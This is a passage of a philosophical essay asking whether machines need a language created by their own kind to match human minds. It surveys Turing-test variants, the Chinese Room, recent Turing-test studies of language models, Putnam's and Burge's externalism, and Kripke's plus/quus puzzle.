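# Does a Machine Need a Language of Its Own Kind's Making to Have a Mind Comparable to Ours?

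## The question, and the tests that examine one machine at a time

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since 1950 about what a machine would have to do before people should credit it with a mind comparable to ours. In most of the tests they have proposed, judges talk to a single machine or watch it act, and compare it with a person. In *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, Paul Schweizer (2012) argued that no such test is enough, however demanding. People do much of their thinking in languages that other people created, and a machine that has mastered English has only shown that it can use a language humans made. He thinks that to match us, machines of its kind would have to be able to create and sustain a language themselves.

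Suppose a machine prints "I'd like a hamburger". When a person types those words, they normally have a thought about hamburgers. The machine may have such a thought, or it may only have produced a string of letters, and the string looks the same in both cases.

Philosophers call the relation between a word or thought and the thing in the world it is about reference, so the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. Mental content is what a thought represents, for example that there is a hamburger on the plate. Believing, wanting and intending are propositional attitudes, which are mental states we identify partly by their content. Wanting a hamburger and wanting a taco are the same attitude with different contents.

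Beliefs and desires matter because we use them to explain what people do. A man crosses the road because he wants a hamburger and believes that the café opposite sells them. This explanation depends on the content of his belief, and would fail if he thought the café was shut. Schweizer holds that treating something as a mind, and not just as a clever piece of engineering, means explaining its behaviour in this way. A machine with a mind like ours would therefore need beliefs and desires that are really about things.

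The last two terms are type and token. If the word "hamburger" appears twice on a menu, the menu contains two tokens (individual instances) of one type (the general word). Schweizer applies the distinction to minds. A cognitive type is a general kind of mind, such as the human mind, and each person is a token of the human type.

### Three claims about communities

Arguments in this area often slide between three different claims about what a thinker owes to others.

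Social externalism is the view that the content of a person's thoughts depends partly on the practices of their language community. Two people might have the same vague idea of what a hamburger is but live in different towns. Cooks and butchers in one town apply the word only to ground beef, while those in the other apply it to any hot patty in a bun, including fish. According to social externalists, when these two people say "I'd like a hamburger", they want slightly different things, even if nothing inside their heads differs. Social externalists take for granted that both people are thinking, and their claim is about which thoughts they have.

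The community requirement is the claim that a creature can have thoughts only if it shares, or has shared, a practice with others. If this is right, a person who had grown up entirely alone would have no thoughts at all. Someone could accept social externalism and still reject the community requirement, by holding that a solitary thinker's thoughts get their content from the thinker's own dealings with food, water and so on.

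Nothing so far specifies what kind of creature the other members of the community must be. A robot that had spent thirty years serving lunch to English speakers and talking to them about it might satisfy the community requirement, and English usage might also fix its mental contents. The own-kind requirement rules this out as a route to parity with humans. Under this requirement, a machine can reach parity only if its own cognitive type is able to create and sustain its sociolinguistic medium, which is a shared language together with the practices, experts and history that give its words their meanings. Parity here means having a mind equivalent to a human's, which is much more than having some mental states, as a dog presumably does.

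Schweizer argues that a machine needs a language made by its own kind to have a mind comparable to ours, but he concedes that a single robot might come to use English words with genuine reference after years among English speakers. So showing that communities matter isn't enough to support his conclusion. He also has to explain why it matters who made the language.

### Conversation as a test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* interprets Turing as claiming only that success would be good grounds for crediting the machine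 with our kind of intelligence. On this reading, something that could not hold a conversation with us might still be intelligent. Schweizer similarly reads the test as treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence, not as its definition.

People often quote a pass mark for this test that comes from a different part of Turing's paper. He predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Both the encyclopedia and *Who are you?* (2026) point out that this was a forecast about technology. Anyone who runs the test still has to choose how long the conversation lasts and what counts as passing.

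The best-known objection is the Chinese Room, from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program gives the sort of answer a person would, even though the answer isn't stated in the story. Enthusiasts took this to show that the machine understood the story.

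Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. He knows no Chinese and identifies the characters only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers match those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. He has everything the program could give a computer, so a computer running the program understands nothing either. Searle concluded that running a program is never sufficient by itself for understanding.

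The systems reply is that the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system would not understand it either, since it is just a part of him.

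That inference is weak as it stands, because a part can have a feature that the whole lacks. A man's cells are microscopic, for example, but he is not. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a related point in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does if certain other conditions for understanding hold. Searle replied to this line of thought that the two subsystems in the man are not remotely alike, because the English-speaking one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another.

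That remark seems to me—or rather to anyone who grants McCarthy his point—

 more promising than the argument about memorising, because it says what the Chinese-speaking system is missing. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had developed the same complaint, and Schweizer rejects the systems reply on Putnam's grounds instead of Searle's. Competent speakers have what Schweizer calls language entry rules, which lead from things to words. Show them a pizza, a taco and a kebab, and they can say that none of these is a hamburger. They also have language exit rules, which lead from words to action. Give them spoken directions to the nearest Burger King, and they can walk there. A computer that only exchanges typed messages has neither, and so it operates "inside a closed loop of syntax". Its symbols lead only to more symbols.

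Putnam's objection does not depend on the experience of the man in the room. An engineer could also address it by giving a machine eyes and hands. Many current models accept photographs and operate software, so they already have some entry and exit rules, but a typed conversation does not test those rules.

### Adding a body

As a remedy, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) proposed the Total Turing Test in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*. The candidate is a robot that must be able to do everything real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that people cannot tell apart from a real person's. Its appearance matters little. It must, for example, recognise a hamburger, pick it up, describe it and complain when it is burned.

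Harnad's main argument is that some words must get their meaning from a connection to things that does not depend on other words. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would go endlessly from one meaningless string to another. He thought that seeing and handling objects supplied the missing connection. He also doubted that a machine could pass even the typed test unless it had the capacities to pass the robotic one.

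Searle had already considered a robot. As Schweizer recounts the exchange, Searle imagined himself back in the control room. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the robot's camera, and some that he sends out move its arms and legs, but he doesn't know either fact. He cannot see the hamburger in front of the camera, and he is still manipulating symbols by their shapes.

Schweizer replies that whether Searle understands Chinese has little bearing on whether the robot does. In the typed test, the symbols Searle handled were the inputs and outputs that the judges assessed. In the robotic test, the inputs include light falling on a sensor and the outputs include a hand closing on a bun, and Searle in his control room has no contact with either.

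Searle also claimed that he could in principle carry out the workings of the entire robot himself and still understand no Chinese. Schweizer grants this, far-fetched as it is, but argues that the conclusion still does not follow, because "Searle" now refers both to the conscious subject and to the whole physical system, body and brain, that is doing what the robot does. Suppose someone says in Chinese, "Raise your right hand and hop on your left foot." The conscious subject cannot follow the instruction because he does not understand it, but the whole system can, or it would not pass the test. Some things are therefore true of the system but false of the subject, so Searle cannot infer from the subject's lack of understanding that the system lacks it too.

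This looks logically correct. It would also seem to rescue the systems reply in the original room, where Searle conflated himself with the whole system in the same way. Schweizer avoids that result only because he has a separate reason, from Putnam, to think the system in the room does not understand.

Harnad blocks Searle's argument in another way. He asks whether the robot can really see, and supposes that Searle tries to do everything the robot does internally without seeing. If Searle receives only the output of the light sensors, he is not doing everything the robot does, so his failure to see doesn't prove that the robot can't. If he does the sensors' job by looking at the objects himself, he sees them.

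Neither argument shows that a successful robot would have a mind. Schweizer acknowledges that defeating a counterexample doesn't prove the original claim, though it shifts the burden of proof to the other side. Harnad holds that no behavioural test can guarantee a mind, since only the candidate could know. Larry Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, objected that this undercuts Harnad's own proposal. If behaviour doesn't give even probable grounds for ascribing thought, adding more behaviour can hardly help. The objection is serious for Harnad because he ties thought to private experience. It has less force against Putnam, who wanted the machine to have a body because its words need some connection with hamburgers before they can be about them.

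Harnad, in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, later labelled typed conversation T2, the robotic test T3, and a test of matching internal workings T4. Schweizer abbreviates his Truly Total Turing Test, which would examine a population of machines, as 4T, but it is unrelated to Harnad's T4.

### What machines have passed so far

For decades no program came near to passing Turing's test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the most careful evidence that this has changed. Interrogators held two typed conversations at once on a split screen, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes chose which was the human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. They gave some language models only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were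 human. They gave others the same instruction and the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

They then ran a 15-minute version with 205 online participants and 396 games. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, where 50% is no better than guessing.

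| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

With a persona, three models passed. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa fulfilled Turing's forecast, since interrogators identified them correctly less than 70% of the time, but neither was indistinguishable from people.

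The result also counts against Harnad's guess that a machine would need robotic capacities to pass the typed test, since these models passed without bodies. But their conversations lasted only 15 minutes, and he could fairly answer that he meant a conversation of any length, perhaps a lifetime.

It is less clear how much the passes show about intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, William Rapaport (2026) argues that there is no single Turing Test and borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing" by an expert. Most of these games were closer to friendly conversation. The interrogators who did best typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions. Jones and Bergen leave open whether experts could reliably catch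 the machines. They suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

Later work supports that caution. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out that judges may fail to tell machine from human either because the two produce the same text or because the judges miss the differences. In a study with over 3,800 participants, they showed people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one written by a person and one by a model. The human judges found GPT-5's answers harder to pick out than GPT-4's, but still did better than chance. GPT-5 did much better than people as a judge, and a simple statistical model based on features such as typos and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. The study used single answers rather than live conversations, so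 it does not overturn Jones and Bergen's result, but it does show that text can fool a human reader and still differ measurably from human text.

A Finnish trial bears more directly on communities. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to train on and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal written Finnish. Games had no time limit and ran from 30 to 100 minutes. The model wrote its own role instructions, which partly answers the worry that models succeed because of researchers' prompts. Judges got 17 of 36 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and were undecided in the other three. With so few games, the trial could have missed a moderate advantage for the judges, but it showed no sign of one. Judges who took colloquial language as a sign of a human did worst.

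Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test shows whether a system can present itself credibly as a member of a particular social world. That seems to describe what the judges were assessing better than "intelligence" does. But a machine could present itself convincingly without being a member, and a social externalist will want to know whether it is one.

Machines have done worse in tests that go beyond typing. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports spoken trials in which listeners judged the best system human 37.8% of the time in English, against 86.7% for real speakers. In Chinese, the best system reached 36.6% and real speakers 70.0%. The systems tested, including GPT-4o, are no longer the newest, so current ones may well do better.

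None of these experiments gave a machine a body, so they do not measure how far the robots of 2026 are from passing the Total Turing Test. The spoken results suggest that the distance is considerable, because speech is a small part of what Harnad asked for and it was enough to identify most of the machines. A robot would have to speak, cook lunch, carry it to the table and notice that the customer is annoyed, all without anyone being able to tell it from a person.

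Even that robot would use a human language that the people around it already spoke. Schweizer sees a difficulty here because he thinks that what its words mean, and what it believes and wants, would depend on those people.

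## How a community can determine what its members think

Schweizer's argument requires that what a person believes depends partly on things outside that person. Most people would probably say that it depends only on what is going on inside the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that Descartes relied on something like this view when he argued that his perceptions and beliefs could be exactly as they were even if the world were nothing like he took it to be. Schweizer relies on a thought experiment about a man with a sore thigh, which the philosopher Tyler Burge devised by developing an idea of Putnam's about water.

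### Water on two planets

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam attacked a theory that he thought earlier philosophers of language had taken for granted. According to this theory, knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and the meaning determines which things the word applies to. It follows that two people in the same psychological state must use the word for the same things. Putnam meant "psychological state" in a narrow sense, as a state a person could be in even if nothing else existed. Ordinary jealousy doesn't qualify, because a man can't be jealous of his neighbour unless he has a neighbour.

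Putnam's counterexample is a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, and even has people who speak English, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain. In about 1750, no one on either planet could yet have told the two liquids apart. An Earth man of that time named Oscar and his double on Twin Earth have the same feelings and say the same words to themselves. But Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his double's refers to XYZ, so what is inside the two men does not determine what their words refer to.

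Putnam argues that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, so chemists did not later narrow a word that had referred to both H2O and XYZ. Someone might teach the word by pointing at a glass and saying "this is water". The teacher means that "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that the glass holds what people normally call water and not, for example, gin. Finding out whether another sample is the same liquid may take a great deal of chemistry. Someone in 1750 who called a flask of XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake, although nobody could have detected it. Putnam allows that the word could have covered both liquids. "Jade" covers two chemically distinct minerals, and if Earth had contained plenty of both H2O and XYZ, there would have been two kinds of water.

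According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Eddy Zemach objected that pointing at a glass of water in 1750 would not have singled out H2O, and that Putnam merely stipulated that it did. This objection is hard to dismiss because it concerns what speakers at the time intended. Putnam concedes that he cannot be certain how ancient Greeks used their word for gold, though he has no serious doubt about present-day English. His story also has a physical problem, since human bodies are mostly water and Oscar's double therefore can't be an exact copy of him. Using a substance that people do not contain, such as aluminium, solves this problem.

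The difference between the planets is chemical. Oscar had no experts on water to rely on in 1750, and Putnam says the example does not involve specialists in the way his later ones do. Other speakers still matter, because the glass has to hold what the community normally calls water. But the two communities talk and behave alike, so the difference in reference comes from the liquid.

### Elms, beeches and the people who can tell them apart

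Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech. He had the same idea of both, roughly that of a common tree that sheds its leaves. Yet he still referred to elms when he said "elm" and to beeches when he said "beech". On a Twin Earth where people had swapped the two words, an exact double of Putnam, with the same vague idea, would have referred to beeches by saying "elm". In this example the trees can be the same on both planets, and only the usage has to differ.

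Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few know how to test whether a ring is really gold. The wearers don't need to know the test, because they can consult someone who does. The community can therefore tell gold from imitations, although most of its members can't. Putnam compared words like "gold" to a steamship, which needs a crew, and complained that philosophers had thought of words too much as if they were hammers, which one person can use alone. He conjectured that every linguistic community divides its labour in this way for at least some words. Other words, such as "chair", need no experts, and "water" had none until chemistry developed.

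Putnam adds that whether we give Jones's word its standard reference also depends on how Jones uses it. If Jones says "elm" only when he sees a fire engine, he isn't talking about elms.

Saul Kripke had described a similar dependence for proper names in his lectures *Naming and Necessity*. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and other people get it from the friends. Someone far along this chain may know only that Richard Feynman is a physicist, a description that fits thousands of people, and still refer to Feynman because the chain leads back to him. Each speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker before. In Kripke's example, a man breaks this condition when he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark.

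Putnam regarded these chains as a special case of social cooperation. They require less than the elm case does, because nobody now alive needs to be able to recognise the thing named. We can refer to Aristotle although everyone who could have recognised him is dead. A speaker can therefore depend on a community's history as well as on its present experts.

### From words to thoughts

The argument so far concerns what words refer to, and Putnam even described the two Oscars as duplicates in their thoughts. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, argued that Putnam should have extended the argument to thoughts. Suppose an Earth man named Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. His double on Twin Earth has never come across water and hopes for the other liquid, which philosophers call twater, so the two men have different hopes.

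Burge argued that "water" in English does not work like "I", a comparison someone might use to resist this conclusion. The reference of "I" changes with the speaker. When Adam and his double both think "I have a headache", there is a sense in which they think the same thing, and each applies it to himself. Putnam encouraged the comparison by claiming that "water" has a hidden component of this kind, roughly "the stuff around here". But an English speaker who landed on Twin Earth, pointed at a lake and called it water would be wrong.

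The step from words to thoughts depends on a premise that some critics reject. We report beliefs by putting a sentence after "that", as in "Adam believes that water is wet". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, philosophers commonly take the sentence after "that", here "water is wet", to express the content of the belief. If they are right, a difference in what that sentence means is also a difference in what the person believes.

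The same entry warns against reading too much into Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head". Donald Davidson compared this to sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it is still on the skin. Similarly, Adam's hope can depend on the lakes around him and still be in his head.

### The patient with arthritis

In the water case, the planets contain different liquids. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a case in which the relevant difference is in how people use a word.

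1. A man has had arthritis for years. He believes that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He then comes to believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, and tells his doctor. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.
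2. Imagine that the same man had grown up in a different community. His body goes through exactly the same physical history, he feels the same pains, and he hears and says the same sounds at the same times, up to the moment when he speaks to the doctor. But in this community doctors, dictionaries and well-informed people use the word "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments as well, including the one in his thigh.
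3. The man in this second community has no word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the idea. What he believes is that he has tharthritis in his thigh, to use the name philosophers have coined for the wider group of ailments. He is right.
4. The two patients therefore have different beliefs, although nothing differs in their bodies, their experiences or their behaviour. The difference comes from the people around them.

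The doctor's reply doesn't produce the difference. Burge points out that the man could have dropped dead as soon as he had spoken.

The argument depends on the patient understanding the word "arthritis" incompletely. If he had understood it fully, he would not have applied it to his thigh, and there would have been no misuse that could count as correct in the second community. An ordinary factual mistake would not be enough, because people in both communities could believe, for example, that damp weather causes arthritis and have the same disease in mind.

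He also has to defer to the doctor, which he does by accepting the correction and dropping his view. Suppose he had answered that he didn't care what doctors said, and that he used "arthritis" for this ache as well as for the ones in his ankles. It would then be natural to say that he had a private word with its own meaning, and the community's usage would not determine what he believed.

Burge claimed that his argument works with any kind of word, including verbs and words for artefacts, colours, social roles and historical styles. Water and elms have a nature that scientists can investigate, so a sceptic might suspect that the argument depends entirely on that nature. Sofas and contracts are useful examples because they have no such hidden nature, and only human practice settles what counts as one. Suppose a woman thinks that a wide armchair is a sofa and that a contract must be in writing.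 Furniture makers and lawyers will correct her, but they would not in a community where they used the words as she does.

If the argument works for her, it applies to a very large part of what people think about. This broad conclusion rests on a few examples, and McKinsey argues in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* that they do not come close to showing what supporters and opponents alike have taken them to show. Burge's general position is also more moderate than the arthritis case might suggest. The abstract of Burge and Muñoz-Suárez (2014), *Interview With Tyler Burge*, describes many mental states as depending on relations to the physical "or in some cases social" environment.

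### Does he believe that he has arthritis?

Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal all deny that the patient in the first step has the belief Burge gives him. Arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, so Segal finds it odd to say that someone who thinks he can have it in his thigh has the concept of arthritis. They hold that the patient has the same concept in both communities, something like tharthritis. Crane (1991) argued in *All The Difference in the World* that the concept is the same because the patient's dispositions to behave are the same in both. Bach added that the odd inferences the patient draws are evidence that he has some notion other than arthritis.

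The patient's mistake when he talks to his doctor, then, is about a word. He believes truly that he has tharthritis in his thigh, but believes falsely that people call it "arthritis". This explains why the doctor in one community corrects his patient and the doctor in the other does not. The two patients can share the belief that people around here call this ache "arthritis", which is false in one place and true in the other, just as "it is raining here" may be.

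Burge's defenders answer that this reinterpretation has unwelcome consequences. The doctor and the patient appear to disagree about the patient's leg, but on this account they do not. The reinterpretation also has to extend beyond the thigh. When the man says that his father had arthritis, or that he has it in his own ankles, he must mean tharthritis there too, so his wife is wrong when she reports that he believes he has arthritis in his ankles. Few people fully understand every word they use, so many ordinary reports of what people believe would turn out to be wrong. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, finds Burge's conclusion highly plausible and counts this widespread reinterpretation as a drawback of rejecting it. She also notes that Burge never offered the thought experiment as a deductive proof, and that his opponents can consistently describe the case their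 own way.

Denying that a speaker has a concept seems more reasonable for some words than for others. The patient doesn't know something he could have found in any dictionary, so it isn't absurd to conclude that he lacks the concept. It would be much stranger to deny that Putnam could believe that a fungus was killing the elms. He must also have more to think with than the idea of a common leafy tree, since he knows that elms are not beeches. An internalist (someone who holds that content depends only on what is inside the thinker) could reply that Putnam thinks of elms as the trees that experts call "elms", an idea his double would share. This reply is coherent, but it turns every thought about elms into a thought about experts and their vocabulary, and a child who is sad that someone has cut down the elm doesn't seem to be thinking about either.

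Burge accepts that a person who incompletely understands something also has "some other content that more or less captures his understanding". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he never makes clear how much someone has to understand before they share the community's concept. The criticism is fair, but a vague boundary doesn't mean that nobody understands enough to share the concept.

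Åsa Wikforss questions a different part of the argument. She grants that the first patient has the ordinary concept of arthritis, but argues that the second may have it too. Experts can be wrong about the things they define. If doctors discovered that arthritis can affect the ligaments, we could say they had learned something about arthritis, not that they had begun to talk about something else. The second community might likewise just have a different theory of the same disease.

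Sawyer answers that Burge is entitled to stipulate that, in the first community, "arthritis" correctly applies only to joints. There can be a fact about whether a community has a false theory even if its members can't tell. The stipulation would be suspicious if communities never differed simply in what they use a word to mean, but they plainly do. For example, one town may call a fish patty in a bun a hamburger while the next town does not, without the two disagreeing about any fact about fish.

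Sawyer also describes a 1986 argument by Burge that does not rely on incomplete understanding. A man knows which objects are sofas and what everyone says about them, but he begins to suspect that they are really religious artefacts and not for sitting on, and he proposes sensible tests of this idea. His physical double lives where the objects that look like sofas really are religious artefacts, and most of them would collapse under a person's weight. The first man has false beliefs about sofas, while his double has true beliefs about something else. Neither has misunderstood a word, so Bach and Crane cannot say that either man lacks the concept.

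With this escape, the objects also differ between the two situations, so the community's usage is no longer the only possible explanation for the difference in belief. Burge himself concluded that social practices are often not "the final arbiter" of what people think, and Sawyer allows that "broad physical externalism" may be the more accurate name for the view. To argue that the community alone makes the difference, one has to return to the arthritis case and defend the claim that a person can think with a concept he only partly understands. That claim seems right on balance, if only because people would otherwise share so few concepts.

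### Another content inside the head?

Other critics accept much of what Burge says about how we report beliefs, but deny that it tells us much about psychology. Brian Loar argued in *Social Content and Psychological Content* that the words after "that" in a belief report don't capture the content that explains what a person does. Suppose a man learns the word "arthrite" in France and the word "arthritis" after moving to England, and never realises that they mean the same thing. While thinking in French, he comes to believe that he has arthritis in his ankles. Years later an English doctor gives him the diagnosis, and he comes to believe it again, with some surprise. In English we would report both beliefs by saying that he thinks he has arthritis in his ankles. Yet they are separate states with different effects, since only the later one makes him buy the English doctor's pills. Loar took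 Burge's patients to be the reverse case, with two reports and a single psychological state.

Jerry Fodor used a similar thought to argue for narrow content, which is content fixed entirely by what is inside the thinker. People act as they do because of what their beliefs and desires are about. What something can cause depends only on its internal features, which exact duplicates share. Content that differs between duplicates therefore cannot cause their behaviour, so beliefs must also have content that duplicates share. A fair comparison of what two people can cause puts both in the same surroundings, so it is no objection that Oscar gets water when he turns on the tap and his double does not. Similarly, an astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon isn't stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth.

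Burge replied that scientists often classify things by what they do in their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ for pumping waste might be so alike that a surgeon could swap them, but they would still be different kinds of organ. Timothy Williamson argued that ordinary content better explains what people do over a longer period, because they then interact a good deal with the world. For example, the two patients say the same sentence to the doctor, but over the following month one looks for another diagnosis and the other takes his arthritis treatment.

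Philosophers also disagree about what narrow content would be. Fodor proposed that it is a rule that determines a thought's ordinary content from the thinker's surroundings. The rule Oscar shares with his double gives the content that water is wet for a thinker on Earth, and that twater is wet for a thinker on Twin Earth. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that such a rule is neither true nor false by itself. Without the surroundings, it represents nothing about the world, so it is hard to see why it should count as content.

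Segal thinks ordinary content is already narrow, so no special kind of content is needed. People once explained burning by phlogiston, which does not exist, so there was none in their environment to determine what they were thinking about. Yet their beliefs about it explained how they reasoned and what they did. Explanations of this sort seem to work whether or not the thing exists, so perhaps the surroundings contribute nothing to content even when it does. This is a good argument against Putnam's water example but a weaker one against Burge, because the chemists who used the word "phlogiston" did exist, and a layman could have deferred to them about what it meant.

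More recent work has not ended the dispute. David Chalmers (2012) has defended a component of meaning that duplicates share and that each can know without investigating the world. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne (2018) have systematically criticised such attempts, while Brie Gertler (2012) argues that nobody has drawn the line between internal and external well enough for there to be a real dispute. Narrow content would not refute Burge. According to the encyclopedia entry *Content, Mental*, Fodor and Loar grant that beliefs have contents that depend on the outside world, and hold that they have narrow contents as well. Narrow content is a bigger problem for Schweizer, who thinks that treating something as a mind means explaining its behaviour by its beliefs and desires. If narrow content alone could explain that behaviour, the explanation would not need the community.

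Externalism also seems to threaten people's knowledge of their own minds. Paul Boghossian imagined someone who moves between Earth and Twin Earth without knowing it and stays long enough for her thoughts to change. She could not tell by reflection whether she was now thinking about water or twater. Burge agrees that she could not compare the two thoughts, but holds that she still knows what she is thinking at any moment, because her thought about her own thought inherits its content. He adds that her concepts would normally change gradually after she arrived, as her commitments to the things around her changed. A newcomer to a community would presumably come under its usage just as gradually.

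### Is there a language for the patient to belong to?

Externalism is certainly the more popular view, though Sawyer's remark to the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now" overstates the agreement. Some of the remaining sceptics distrust the use of thought experiments. Experimental philosophers have found that people's intuitions about thought experiments of this kind differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the linguist Noam Chomsky is among those who think that understanding the nature of belief requires empirical research.

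Chomsky also doubts that "a public language" refers to anything real. He thinks linguists should study the system in an individual speaker's brain, and regards "English" and "Chinese" as loose labels that depend heavily on politics. People call Mandarin and Cantonese dialects of one language, although their speakers cannot understand each other. Villagers on either side of the Dutch-German border may understand each other's dialects well and still be said to speak different languages. If English is not a definite thing, it is unclear what could make the patient's use of "arthritis" a mistake in English. On this view, the patient used his own word in his own way, and later found it convenient to copy the doctor.

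Chomsky is probably right about the labels, but Burge needs only a patient, some people whose usage the patient accepts as a standard, and a fact about how those people use one word. He does not need a language with borders. Rheumatologists in Mumbai and Manchester can share a use of "arthritis" while differing over much of the rest of their English. Someone who works with both lawyers and builders may have two groups to defer to over "contract", and then it may be unclear what she believes, but such cases do not show that nobody ever defers to anyone. Chomsky's remaining objection is that the patient merely changes his verbal habits when he accepts the correction. This faces the same difficulty as the similar claim by Bach and Crane, because the patient went to the doctor about his leg and thinks he was wrong about his leg.

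If Burge is right, what the patient believes depends on the practice he belongs to and on whose corrections he accepts. The argument sets no condition on who created that practice. English-speaking doctors took the word "arthritis" from Greek, and their patients can believe that they have arthritis without being able to invent a medical vocabulary or even knowing that the word came from Greek.

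## Whether thinking at all requires other speakers

Burge's patient grew up among other speakers in both versions of the story. The community requirement implies that if he had grown up completely alone, he would have had no thoughts about his thigh or anything else.

This claim is much stronger than social externalism, and nobody can establish it just by showing that experts help determine what their neighbours think. It allows some solitary thinking, since it rules out thought only in creatures that have never shared a practice with others. A sailor shipwrecked at thirty can go on thinking alone on an empty island for the rest of his life. The test case is a person who has been alone since birth, whom philosophers call Crusoe, although Defoe's Crusoe grew up among English speakers in York.

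### Plus and quus

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. Nobody else can tell when he has it, and he cannot define "S" in other words. If he writes "S" today, he may be having the same sensation as last week, or he may be misremembering and having a different one. He has nothing to check his impression against. Whatever seems right to him will be right, and Wittgenstein concluded that "here we can't talk about 'right'".

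The diary is in a private language, one that nobody else could understand. Crusoe's language would only be solitary, since a visitor could learn his word for coconuts by watching him, so an argument about the diary does not by itself apply to his language. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) extended the difficulty to words of every kind. Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and did not endorse the result.

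Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5 to be consistent with her past use of "plus". He suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Question | Answer if she meant plus | Answer if she meant quus |
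|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 + 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

Everything she has said so far fits both columns. The sceptic accepts her arithmetic and grants that she perfectly remembers everything she has ever done or thought. He asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant plus. Choosing a number larger than 57 would not help her, because everyone has done only finitely many sums.

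She might reply that she learned a general method of putting two heaps of stones together and counting them all. But she has only counted heaps of a limited size, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. A mental picture or a feeling of understanding could accompany either function.

Her dispositions look more promising. Even before anyone asked, she was disposed to answer 125. Kripke raised three objections to this reply:

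- Some numbers are so long that she would die before she had finished reading them. She has no disposition to add those correctly, so her dispositions also fit a function that departs from addition only there.
- People make systematic mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means, he has correctly worked out some other function.
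- A disposition concerns what she will say, while the meaning of "plus" determines what she ought to say.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the argument applies to thoughts as well as words. If nothing makes it true that a speaker meant plus, then nothing makes it true that she believed that 68 plus 57 is 125.

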